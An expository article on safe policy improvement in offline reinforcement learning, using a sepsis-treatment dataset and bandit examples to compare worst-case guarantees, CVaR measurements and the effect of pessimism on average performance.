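# Worst-case and average performance in safe policy improvement

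## Improving a policy from a fixed set of past data

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An organisation has a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and a record of what happened while that policy was in use. The task is to compute a better policy from the record alone, and to guarantee with high probability that the new policy will not do noticeably worse than the old one. The problem comes up in medicine, online marketing, inventory control and finance, when there is data on past decisions and a live trial of a new policy is too risky or too slow.

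### States, actions and returns

Sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure, is one of the field's standard cases. Physicians in intensive care decide every few hours how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors). *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) turns the records of 19,275 patients into a reinforcement learning problem. It divides each stay into four-hour steps. At each step the patient is in a *state*, which summarizes measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. The main experiments sort these measurements into 750 clusters and treat each cluster as one state. The physician then takes an *action*, which is one of 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. A *reward* scores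 the outcome. It is zero at every step but the last, when it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* uses an MDP with 750 patient states and two more states, survival and death, where the process ends.

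"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. This is a demanding assumption for patients, because the cluster has to capture everything in their history that is relevant to the next dose. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated a coarser clustering, with 100 clusters, from different random starting points, the resulting treatment choices agreed with the original ones only about 26% of the time. A poor choice of states causes errors that care in the later steps cannot remove.

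A policy π assigns to each state a probability for each action. Its *expected return*, or performance, is the average discounted sum of rewards that it collects:

ρ(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

In the sepsis problem, only the last reward is nonzero. Gottesman and colleagues set γ to 0.95, and the average stay lasted 13 steps. 0.95¹³ is about 0.51, so survival is worth about 51 at the start of an average stay and death about −51. Since 21% of these patients died, the physicians' policy scores roughly 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30. A policy under which nobody died would score about 50, or more if it also shortened the stays.

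Value functions break this total down by situation. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. The two depend on each other through the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Anyone who knows T and R can find an optimal policy by policy iteration: compute Q for the current policy, switch in every state to the action with the highest Q, and repeat until nothing changes.

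### Learning without a trial

Hospitals do not know T. An online learner would discover it by trying actions and observing the results, but this is often undesirable or dangerous in robotics and healthcare, as Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) point out in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. *Offline* reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, avoids this trial and error. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) defines the setting as one with a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each containing a state, action, reward and next state, and no further contact with the environment.

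SPI adds a *baseline policy*, π_b, which is the policy already in use and usually also the one that produced the data. In the sepsis case, it is the physicians' existing practice. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) note in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* that an untested policy is a risk to the business, and that a hospital or investment manager will not normally allow one without some assurance about how it compares with current practice.

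Old records can only partly replace a trial. One common way to evaluate a new policy on them is to look for patients who happened to receive the treatments the policy would have chosen at every step. Of the 3,855 patients Gottesman and colleagues set aside for testing, an average of 25 matched, and their stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with the usual 13. An estimate based on so few patients, and such unusual ones, cannot establish whether a policy is fit for use.

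### The estimated model

What the dataset does offer is counts. Let N(s, a) be the number of times that action a occurs in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times that state s′ followed. The natural estimate of the transition probability is the observed frequency:

T̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

The average recorded reward is likewise the estimate of R(s, a). Together, these estimates define the *estimated model*, an MDP usually called the maximum-likelihood MDP. If a state-action pair never occurs in the data, the ratio is undefined, and Engelen and colleagues disable the action in that state.

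Suppose physicians gave one dose to 200 patients in the same state, and 150 of them moved to a milder state. The estimated probability of improvement is 0.75, and it is unlikely to be off by more than about 0.06. If they gave another dose to two patients and both improved, the estimate is 1, although this would happen a quarter of the time even if the true probability were one half. The estimated model includes both probabilities but not the number of patients used to estimate each one.

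Low counts for some state-action pairs are hard to avoid. With 750 states and 25 actions there are 18,750 pairs, and 19,275 patients with 13 steps each provide about 250,000 decisions. That would be about 13 observations per pair if physicians spread their choices evenly, but they do not, so some pairs have fewer.

The estimated model can still be very accurate for the policy that produced the data. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used such a model to simulate 2.5 million courses of illness under the clinicians' own policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality. But this agreement tests the model on state-action pairs that are common in the data, so it is weak evidence about an improved policy, which would make different choices.

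### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

After estimating a model from the data, the simplest next step is to choose the policy with the highest expected return in that model, with no allowance for uncertainty. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) calls this Basic RL. It would be sensible if every state-action pair had thousands of observations.

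When data are scarce, choosing the policy with the highest estimated value has a systematic fault, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because the average of the maximum of several noisy numbers is at least as large as the maximum of their averages. For example, if three treatments are all truly worth zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation one, then choosing the treatment with the highest estimate will overstate its value by 0.85 on average.

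Uneven counts make this problem worse, because the noisiest estimates are the most likely to be far too high. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest case, a single choice with no later consequences, and found that one lucky trial can be enough to make a poor option look best. Suppose an established treatment works for 60% of patients and has been tried on a thousand, while an alternative works for 30% and has been tried on one. There is a 30% chance that this one patient recovered, in which case the alternative has a perfect record, Basic RL switches to it, and the success rate halves. Even a million more patients on the established treatment would not reduce that chance.

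The errors also spread through a sequence of decisions. The value of an action includes the value of the states it leads to, so an overestimate late in the sequence inflates the estimated value of everything that leads up to it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a small example. From the starting state, moving right gives a reward of zero and ends the episode. Moving left also gives zero, but leads to a state with many available actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Moving left is worse on average, but one of the many noisy actions is likely to look good by chance, and the learner may go left to reach it.

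Gottesman and colleagues saw this kind of failure in the sepsis records. Their learned policies tended towards minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records showed poor outcomes for aggressive treatment and contained very few cases where it was withheld. The estimated model also gave its own optimal policy a value of about 70, which is not credible. Physicians scored 30, and 50 already means no deaths, so to reach 70 a policy would have to prevent every death and cut stays to roughly half their length. Part of the excess may be due to the crude patient states rather than small counts, since the experiment did not separate the two.

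Petrik and colleagues worked out how far Basic RL can fall short. Let e(s, a) be an upper limit on the total difference between the estimated and the true transition probabilities for a pair, and let R_max be the largest possible reward. The loss against the truly optimal policy is then at most

2γR_max / (1 − γ)² × max e(s, a).

For γ = 0.95, the factor in front of the error is 760 R_max. A bigger problem is that the maximum covers all state-action pairs, so one badly estimated pair is enough to make the bound useless, even if a good policy would never visit that state. The bound also concerns only the distance from the optimum, and Petrik and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the policy will be as good as the baseline.

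One practical approach is to ban actions that people rarely took. Komorowski and colleagues did this in their sepsis system, the AI Clinician. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians in the data had chosen the action it recommends. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, on herbal prescriptions, likewise kept to treatment intensities already seen in practice, and still called for prospective trials before routine use. Such a cut-off is reasonable, but it does not by itself quantify the chance that the new policy is worse than the old one.

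### The safety requirement

SPI asks for that figure. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the requirement as follows, with M* for the true environment and π_new for the learned policy:

P( ρ(π_new, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return in the real environment is no more than ζ below the baseline's. The guarantee tolerates a loss of up to ζ and may fail with probability at most δ. In the sepsis example, suppose ζ = 2 and δ = 0.05. The physicians' policy has an expected return of 30, so the new policy's must be at least 28 with probability at least 0.95. If the length of stays doesn't change, two points of return correspond to about two percentage points of mortality, so a tolerance that looks small in units of return can be large in terms of mortality.

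On one reading, δ limits how often a method fails over many datasets. The true environment and the baseline stay fixed, while the dataset varies and so does the policy that the method learns from it. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, in which the dataset is fixed and the probability is taken over the environments that remain plausible given the data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) stress in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that calling a policy safe expresses a belief based on the data and does not describe a property of the policy itself.

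Papers also differ in the minimum performance they require of the new policy. Thomas and colleagues let the user choose any minimum, and their algorithm returns either a policy or a message that it found no solution. Petrik and colleagues require the new policy to be no worse than the baseline, which amounts to ζ = 0. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) sets a stricter requirement, under which a policy is adopted only if it is certified to outperform the baseline. Galesloot and colleagues remark that with a positive ζ, the new policy may satisfy the requirement without improving on the baseline.

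"Safe" therefore has a narrow meaning here, since a new policy that is only as good as a harmful baseline still counts as safe. The guarantee also assumes that the future will resemble the past, as Thomas and colleagues state explicitly. The formula does not limit how bad the outcome may be in the cases that δ allows, so experimenters also report measures such as the 1%-CVaR, the average performance over the worst 1% of training runs.

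### Bad updates and missed gains

Returning the baseline policy unchanged trivially meets the requirement, because its loss against itself is zero whatever the data. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those the requirement permits. How cautious to be depends on how much worse a bad update is than a missed gain.

Laroche and colleagues give two reasons to worry more about a harmful update than a missed improvement. Many learned policies run on a large number of separate devices that nobody can patch quickly. In crop management or clinical testing, years may pass before anyone can judge the result of a treatment. A harmful policy could stay in use all that time, losing users' trust and doing irreversible damage. A missed improvement is usually easier to recover, because more data come in while the old policy stays in use, and the next attempt starts from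 a larger dataset.

But if a better sepsis policy would save one more patient in every hundred, each year of delay also leads to avoidable deaths, even if those deaths are hard to see. Thomas and colleagues concede that their algorithms tend to need more data than ordinary ones before they produce any improvement, but Laroche and colleagues reported that baseline bootstrapping, which copies the old policy wherever data are scarce, raised both average performance and safety in their experiments. It is therefore unclear how much a safety guarantee lowers expected return, or whether it must lower it at all.

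## What "worst case" and "mean" measure

Whether a method can improve both safety and average performance depends on how the experimenter measures each. In reinforcement learning, "worst case" can mean at least four things: the return in the least favourable environment that fits the data, a low percentile of the return over plausible environments, the average result over the datasets on which the method does worst, and the outcome of the worst episode. A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another.

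### Plausible environments

An uncertainty set contains every environment close enough to the estimated model to be plausible given the data. Laroche and colleagues define closeness by an error function e(s, a), which shrinks as the pair's count grows. An environment M belongs to the set Ξ if, for every state-action pair, its transition probabilities differ from the estimated ones by at most e(s, a) in total and its average reward differs by at most e(s, a) × R_max. The worst case for a policy π is its expected return in the least favourable member of the set:

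min ρ(π, M) over all M in Ξ

This minimum does not depend on how likely each environment is, so a single environment at the edge of the set can determine the result.

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed criteria that do take likelihood into account. They need a probability distribution over environments, which comes from combining a prior belief with the dataset D (the result is the *posterior*). Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, write the percentile criterion as

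max over π and y of { y : P( ρ(π, M) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ }

For each policy, y is the highest return that the policy reaches with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The criterion selects the policy with the highest y. Setting δ = 0 gives the worst case over all environments that the posterior allows, and δ = 0.5 gives the median. A common choice is δ = 0.05. In finance, y is called the *value at risk*.

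Laroche and colleagues adapt the criterion to SPI by maximising the average return over the posterior, subject to the SPI requirement, whose probability is also taken over the posterior. This moves the percentile from the objective to the constraint, which compares the new policy with the baseline in the same environment. If the real environment is harsher than the estimated model, both policies may have lower returns, but the new one still meets the constraint as long as it keeps up with the baseline.

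*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how far the value in the worst environment can fall below the percentile value. A single action leads to one of three outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Their average probabilities under the posterior are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, so the expected reward is about 0.19. With δ = 0.2, a standard construction produces an uncertainty set whose worst member gives the −1 outcome a probability of 0.18, which lowers the expected reward to 0.025. The paper reports a percentile value of 0.17, though an exact calculation from the same posterior gives 0.15. The posterior probability that the expected reward is as low as 0.025 is only about 2%, so a user who wanted protection at the 20% level would be planning for something ten times rarer.

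Researchers use uncertainty sets anyway because optimising the percentile is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Behzadian and colleagues prove that if the set contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy's worst return within the set is a lower bound on its real return at that confidence. Optimising for the worst environment in the set therefore gives a cautious answer to the percentile problem.

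### Bayesian and frequentist guarantees

The percentile criterion gives a Bayesian guarantee, with the probability running over environments. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, contrast such guarantees with frequentist ones, where it runs over datasets. Behzadian and colleagues formulate the frequentist version for a method that returns both a policy F(D) and an estimate of its return G(D). The estimate must be no higher than the true return in at least a share 1 − δ of all the datasets that the true environment M* could have produced:

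P( ρ(F(D), M*) ≥ G(D) | M* ) ≥ 1 − δ

The two readings can give different answers for the same problem. In the earlier example, the established treatment has a 60% success rate, and the alternative has a 30% rate and a single recorded patient. Basic RL wrongly switches in 30% of datasets, which is its frequentist failure rate. A Bayesian instead calculates the probability that switching is a mistake given the observed dataset. If that patient recovered and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the alternative is worse than the established treatment is 36%. If earlier knowledge instead suggested a rate near 30% (a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 7), the probability is about 95%.

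A hospital wants the Bayesian answer, but that answer is only as reliable as the prior. A frequentist guarantee needs no prior, but Behzadian and colleagues warn that it may need an excessive amount of data to be useful.

Authors do not always label guarantees consistently. Laroche and colleagues call their bounds for baseline bootstrapping Bayesian and contrast them with the frequentist bounds of methods that reweight recorded episodes. But their proof uses nearly the same inequality that Petrik and Russell use for a guarantee over random datasets.

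### The unluckiest datasets

With a simulator, an experimenter can measure how a method behaves over many datasets. In one experiment, Laroche and colleagues kept the environment and the baseline fixed, generated a dataset, trained a policy on it with each method, and computed that policy's expected return in the true environment. They did this 100,000 times and averaged the lowest 1% of the results (1,000 runs). This average is the 1%-CVaR, or conditional value at risk. Value at risk is the cut-off between the worst 1% of runs and the rest. CVaR averages the runs below the cut-off, so it also reflects how bad they are. The 100%-CVaR is the mean of all the runs.

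A bad run can mean different things in different set-ups. In another of their benchmarks, Random MDPs, each run has a new environment as well as a new dataset, so the lowest 1% can include both unlucky data and environments where improvement is difficult. In their helicopter simulation, they trained neural networks 15 times on each of 20 datasets, and results also varied with the random starting point of training. They tested these policies over a limited number of steps, which added measurement error. Even the baseline, which never changed, had a 10%-CVaR that differed from its mean, because the lowest tenth of any set of noisy measurements lies below their average.

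### The worst episode

Expected return is an average over episodes, so none of the measures so far depends on how much the outcomes of one policy vary. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) distinguish risk during training from risk after learning, when the policy is fixed. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures the second kind by running each trained policy many times and applying CVaR to the returns. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) does the same for a simulated HIV treatment, averaging the worst 10 of 500 episodes. Laroche and colleagues also use the term CVaR, but they apply it to bad policies that result from unlucky datasets, not to unlucky episodes under one policy. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017) study policies that maximise a chosen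 quantile of the cumulative reward instead of its expectation.

SPI does not address the risk that comes from chance within the environment. This risk remains even when the model is perfect, whereas uncertainty about the environment shrinks as data accumulate. In the sepsis records, the physicians' policy has an expected return of about 30, but 21% of patients die. A new policy with an expected return of 31 meets the requirement at ζ = 0, but about a fifth of patients may still die under it.

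A policy can also pass while making bad episodes more common. Suppose the baseline earns 0.4 in every episode, and the new policy earns 1 in half of them and 0 in the rest. The expected return rises to 0.5, so this counts as an improvement, even though half the episodes are now worse than any under the baseline. Anyone who wants to prevent this has to penalise such outcomes in the reward or add a separate constraint.

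### A proved bound and a measured CVaR

A proof of safety applies to every environment that satisfies its assumptions, and it gives a figure before anyone uses the policy. Petrik and Russell note that if the figure is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or keep the baseline. A measured CVaR describes how one method performed in the environments the experimenter chose to simulate. A hospital with a single dataset cannot compute it or tell whether its dataset is one of the unlucky ones.

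The two figures also measure different things. A bound with δ = 0.01 gives a level that the policy reaches with probability at least 99%. It places no limit on the remaining 1%, which are the runs that the 1%-CVaR averages. A 1%-CVaR above the baseline does imply that at least 99% of the runs were above it too, because the average of the worst 1% cannot be higher than the cut-off separating them from the rest.

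Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) report both figures for the same experiment in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*. Their test problem, Wet Chicken, involves a boat that earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline had a performance of 29.5. They set up one provably safe method to fall at most 8 below that, which gives a bound of 21.5. With 5,000 recorded steps, the measured 1%-CVaR was 29.6, slightly above the baseline. With a million steps, it was 32.1. The bound stayed at 21.5 because the method's settings fix it in advance. It needed to hold in 99% of the 10,000 runs, and it held in all of them. The bound was therefore far too low in this environment, though losses could come closer to 8 in others.

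A method without a proof can also do better in tests than one with a proof. Laroche and colleagues tested two versions of baseline bootstrapping, and the one without a proof was usually safer.

### Mean and normalised performance

Mean performance involves two averages. The first is over the episodes of a single policy and gives its expected return ρ. The second is over the policies that a method learns from many independently drawn datasets. A high mean therefore shows that a method does well on a typical draw of the data, but a few of its policies may still be very bad.

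Raw returns are hard to compare between environments, because a return of 0.5 may be excellent in one and poor in another. Laroche and colleagues therefore rescale each result:

normalised performance = (ρ − ρ_baseline) / (ρ_optimal − ρ_baseline)

The baseline scores 0, the optimal policy scores 1, and anything below 0 is worse than the baseline. The tolerance ζ has to be divided by the difference between the optimal and baseline returns to put it on the same scale.

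The normalised score divides a policy's gain or loss against the baseline by the gap between the optimal and baseline returns. When the baseline is close to optimal, this gap is small, so even a minor loss gives a large negative score. Suppose the optimal return is 0.60 and a new policy loses 0.02 against the baseline. The normalised score is −0.1 if the baseline return is 0.40, but −2 if it is 0.59.

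In the hardest Random MDPs setting that Laroche and colleagues tested, the baseline's return was 90% of the way from the return of a policy that acts at random to that of the optimal policy. A normalised score of −0.5 there corresponds to a policy 85% of the way up, which they reasonably describe as still a good performance. The score cannot exceed 1 but can fall far below −1, so an average over environments with baselines of different quality gives most weight to losses where the baseline was nearly optimal. Reporting each level of baseline quality separately, as they do, is better.

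### Choosing between two methods

Suppose an experimenter tests two methods on 1,000 datasets from the same environment, in which the baseline has an expected return of 0.40.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Return in 990 runs | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Return in the other 10 runs | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Mean performance | 0.575 | 0.519 |
| 1%-CVaR | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 10%-CVaR | 0.527 | 0.509 |

Method A has a higher mean, but method B has a much better 1%-CVaR. If the optimal return is 0.60, A has a normalised mean of 0.87 and a normalised 1%-CVaR of −1.75, while B has a normalised mean of 0.59 and a normalised 1%-CVaR of 0.05.

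The ranking depends on how much of the tail the experimenter includes. The 10%-CVaR covers the worst 100 runs, 90 of which are ordinary successes, and A does better on that measure. The methods tie at the 7%-CVaR. A paper that reports only the 10%-CVaR could therefore present A as both safer and better on average.

The SPI requirement does not distinguish the two methods well either. If these frequencies are the true probabilities, both methods satisfy the requirement with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.01, since A falls below the baseline in exactly 1% of runs. A's result would be the same if its ten bad runs had scored 0.39. With δ = 0.005, A fails unless ζ is at least 0.35.

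Failures this rare are also easy to miss. An experimenter who tried method A on only 100 datasets would have a 37% chance of seeing no bad runs, and in that case would conclude that A was better in every respect.

If an organisation will deploy one policy and cannot take it back, choosing A over B gives it a 99% chance of gaining 0.06 and a 1% chance of losing 0.36. The expected gain is about 16.5 times the expected loss, so A is the better choice even for a single deployment if the return captures everything that matters. B is better if a return of 0.05 has consequences that the reward function leaves out, such as bankruptcy, lasting damage or the loss of users' trust, and these make each unit of loss more than about 16.5 times as important as a unit of gain. That is quite possible for a clinic or a power grid. If the organisation can notice a failure early and go back to the baseline, the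 loss is much smaller and the case for A is stronger.

Across many independent deployments, A's bad runs matter less to the total. If ten organisations each learn a policy from their own data, A's average falls behind B's only if at least two have bad runs, a probability of about 0.4%. With a thousand organisations, A would fall behind only if more than a hundred had bad runs, and the expected number is ten. An owner who receives the combined return should choose A. But gains elsewhere don't help patients at a hospital whose policy scores 0.05, so a regulator responsible for each hospital separately could reasonably insist on B.

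Deployments are independent in this sense only if each uses a policy learned from its own dataset. A manufacturer that trains one policy with method A and installs it on 1,000 devices has drawn only one dataset, so there is a 1% chance that every device performs at 0.05.

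## Why caution can lower or raise the average

Pessimism means choosing actions by a low estimate of their value, with the estimate lowered more where data are scarcer. This screens out actions that look good only by luck, which raises mean performance, but it also screens out some good actions, which lowers it. The net change depends on which effect is larger. Both effects appear even in a one-step *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, where a learner picks one of several options, receives a reward and stops.

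Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put the main strategies into one formula. If the records contain n trials of an option, with a sample mean of μ̂, the option's index is

μ̂ + α / √n

and the learner picks the option with the highest index. A negative α is pessimistic. The standard error of a sample mean is also proportional to 1/√n, so with equally noisy options the formula subtracts the same number of standard errors from each. Setting α = 0 gives *greedy* choice, which is Basic RL in a problem with one step. A positive α is optimistic and favours rarely tried options, which makes sense for a learner who can go on experimenting.

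### One well-tested option and twenty others

Suppose the records contain 400 trials of option A, whose true value is 0.50, and four trials of each of twenty other options. Each trial's reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error is 0.025 for A and 0.25 for each of the others. A pessimistic learner that subtracts three standard errors (α = −1.5) from each sample mean lowers A's by 0.075 and the others' by 0.75.

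If the others are all worth 0.40, the learner should stay with A. But the highest of the twenty sample means averages about 0.87, so a greedy learner switches in more than 99.9% of datasets and earns 0.40. Under the pessimistic rule, one of the others needs a sample mean of about 1.18 to beat A. That happens in only 2% of datasets, so mean performance is almost 0.50.

If the others are all worth 0.60, greedy choice again switches nearly every time, and here switching is the better choice. The pessimistic rule switches in about 20% of datasets and misses the 0.10 gain in the rest, so its mean is 0.52.

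| Standard errors subtracted | Mean performance if the others are worth 0.40 | Mean performance if the others are worth 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Subtracting one standard error hardly helps, because the estimate for the most overestimated of twenty options is typically almost two standard errors above its true value. If the two cases are equally likely, subtracting two standard errors gives the highest overall mean, 0.53, compared with 0.50 for greedy choice and 0.51 for subtracting three. An optimistic rule would do the same as greedy choice here, since it adds the same bonus to all twenty.

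Part of the loss comes from judging each option on its own data. A learner who knew that the other twenty options were all worth the same could pool their 80 trials. The pooled mean has a standard error of 0.056, small enough to tell 0.40 from 0.60 in about 96% of datasets. The learner would do well in both cases.

### Every rule has much the same worst case

Xiao and colleagues judge a rule by its *regret*, the true mean of the best option minus the true mean of the chosen one, averaged over datasets. They hold the number of trials of each option fixed and look for the true means that make this regret largest. This worst case is over environments, whereas the 1%-CVaR averages over unlucky datasets. A rule is *minimax optimal* if no other rule has a smaller worst-case regret.

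By this standard, pessimistic, greedy and optimistic choice are all minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. With k options, and n_min trials of the least-tried one, the regret of each is at most

12 √( log(k/δ) / n_min ),

provided α lies between −√(2 log(k/δ)) and +√(2 log(k/δ)), where δ is a small number that depends on k and n_min. No rule can bring the worst case below a constant times 1/√n_min. The example shows why. Four trials cannot reveal whether an option is slightly better or slightly worse than A, so a rule that avoids such options loses in one case and a rule that accepts them loses in the other.

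The theorem describes how regret shrinks as data grow, but it is little help with a particular dataset. With 21 options, the bound falls to 0.1 only when the least-tried option has about 88,000 trials.

### No rule is best everywhere

A more demanding standard would require a rule to come close to the best achievable regret on every *instance*, meaning every combination of true means and trial counts. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can do this. Their proof uses two options with normally distributed rewards, and two instances. Option 1 is better by Δ in the first instance, and option 2 is better by Δ in the second. If single trials have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two sample means has an average of +Δ or −Δ and a standard deviation of σ = √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

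1. An even-handed rule picks whichever option has the higher sample mean. It errs with probability Φ(−Δ/σ) on both instances, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on testing one hypothesis against another, every rule errs at least this often on one of the two.
2. A tilted rule picks option 1 unless option 2's sample mean is ahead by more than t. On the first instance, it errs with the smaller probability Φ(−(Δ + t)/σ). If t is of the order of 1/√n_min, the tilted rule is still minimax optimal. A rule tilted the other way has the same advantage on the second instance.
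3. Whatever rule the learner uses, a tilted rule therefore beats it on one of the instances. For a fixed Δ, the ratio between their regrets grows without limit as data accumulate.

With 100 trials of each option, a tilt of 0.1 and Δ = 0.14, the even-handed rule errs in 16% of datasets on either instance, while the tilted rule errs in 4% on the first and 39% on the second. The proof uses a much larger gap, Δ = 1 in this case. At that gap, the tilted rule errs about 200 times less often on the first instance, but both rules' error rates are below one in a trillion. The unlimited ratio therefore matters little in practice. The important result is that any tilt that reduces errors on one instance increases them on its mirror image.

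### How often pessimism wins

Some instances may still be more common than others. Xiao and colleagues consider datasets with unlimited trials of m randomly chosen options out of k, and one trial of each of the rest. Pessimism does well if at least one good option is among the well-tested ones. Optimism needs all the bad options to be well tested, so that anything still uncertain is good. When they compare upper bounds on regret, pessimism has the lower bound with probability at least

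1 − m!(k − m)! / k!

If chance decided which options people tested, the probability that at least one well-tested option is better than at least one of the others would be one half for two options and at least 1 − 1/k for k options. With five well-tested options out of twenty, it would be above 99.99%. In the example where the others are worth 0.60, the only well-tested option is the worst of 21, which would happen by chance one time in 21.

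A rule with a lower upper bound on regret can still have higher actual regret, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations, with up to 10,000 instances for each number of options. With two options, pessimism and optimism each did best on half of the instances, but as the number of options grew, the share on which pessimism did best approached 100%.

A count of wins does not measure how large they are, and people do not choose what to test at random. A hospital's records, for example, contain mostly treatments that its physicians believed in. If the physicians were right, these figures understate pessimism's advantage, and if they were following a bad habit, the figures overstate it. In simulations with 100 options, pessimism did best when the data concentrated on the best or tenth-best option, and optimism did best when there was little data on the top options.

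### Regret and the error bar on the best option

A short inequality shows what pessimism needs from the data. Suppose that every option's true mean μ_i lies within b_i of its sample mean μ̂_i. The pessimistic rule picks the option p with the highest lower limit, μ̂_p − b_p. Let * mark the truly best option. Then

μ_* − μ_p ≤ μ_* − (μ̂_p − b_p) ≤ μ_* − (μ̂_* − b_*) ≤ 2b_*

The first step holds because p's true mean is at least its lower limit. The second holds because p has the highest lower limit, and the third because the best option's lower limit is at most 2b_* below its true mean. The regret is therefore at most twice the error bar on the best option, however uncertain the others are.

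In the example, three-standard-error bars cover all 21 true means in about 94% of datasets. If A is the best option, its error bar is 0.075 and the regret is at most 0.15. If another option is best, its error bar is 0.75 and the bound is 1.5, which is useless.

The same argument works for any option, so a pessimistic choice is at most 2b_A worse than A, whether or not A is the best option. If A is the baseline, this is a safe policy improvement guarantee with ζ = 0.15. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) applies the same reasoning to whole policies. If a method never overestimates any policy's value and picks the policy with the highest estimate, its loss is at most the amount by which it underestimates the best policy.

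Xiao and colleagues use the inequality to define a standard that does distinguish between the rules. They divide the regret on each instance by the error that a good estimator would make in estimating the best option's value, even if it knew which option that was. For pessimism, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of trials, which is close to the best possible. No such limit holds for greedy and optimistic choice. However, the weighting favours pessimism. When the best option has only four trials, the instance counts as hard, so a large regret counts for less, and these are the cases where pessimism misses improvements. Xiao and colleagues therefore present the result as a description of when pessimism helps, which is when the data are informative about the best option.

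### Greedy choice needs data about every policy

Greedy choice has no such protection. Its regret can be as large as the best option's error bar plus the chosen option's, and the chosen option may be the one with the widest error bar of all. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, extend this analysis to policies with many steps. They show that the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimated value is at most the sum of two terms:

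- the smallest value, over all policies, of that policy's shortfall from the optimum plus the amount by which the method underestimates it;
- the largest amount by which the method overestimates any policy.

The first term is small if at least one good policy has an accurate estimate. The second is small only if the method doesn't overestimate any policy by much. Underestimating a policy therefore does no harm as long as another good policy has an accurate estimate, but a single large overestimate can lead the method to choose a bad policy.

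For Basic RL, the second term becomes the largest uncertainty about the value of any policy. The sepsis problem, with 750 states and 25 actions, has 25⁷⁵⁰ deterministic policies. Because these policies share state-action pairs, the data need not cover each policy separately, but they must cover every pair that could make a policy look attractive. Pessimism shrinks this term, and at full strength removes it, but it can as much as double the uncertainty in the first term.

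Buckman and colleagues give an extreme example with 1,000 actions. The first pays off 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials. The rest pay off 1% of the time and have one trial each. At least one of the 999 bad actions almost certainly has a perfect record by luck, while the good action almost certainly doesn't. Choosing the action with the best record therefore nearly always selects a bad one, which earns 0.01 on average instead of 0.99. They argue that real problems are similar, because bad policies far outnumber good ones and most policies have little data. This is plausible for large problems, but they infer it from general features of real tasks and do not measure how common such cases are.

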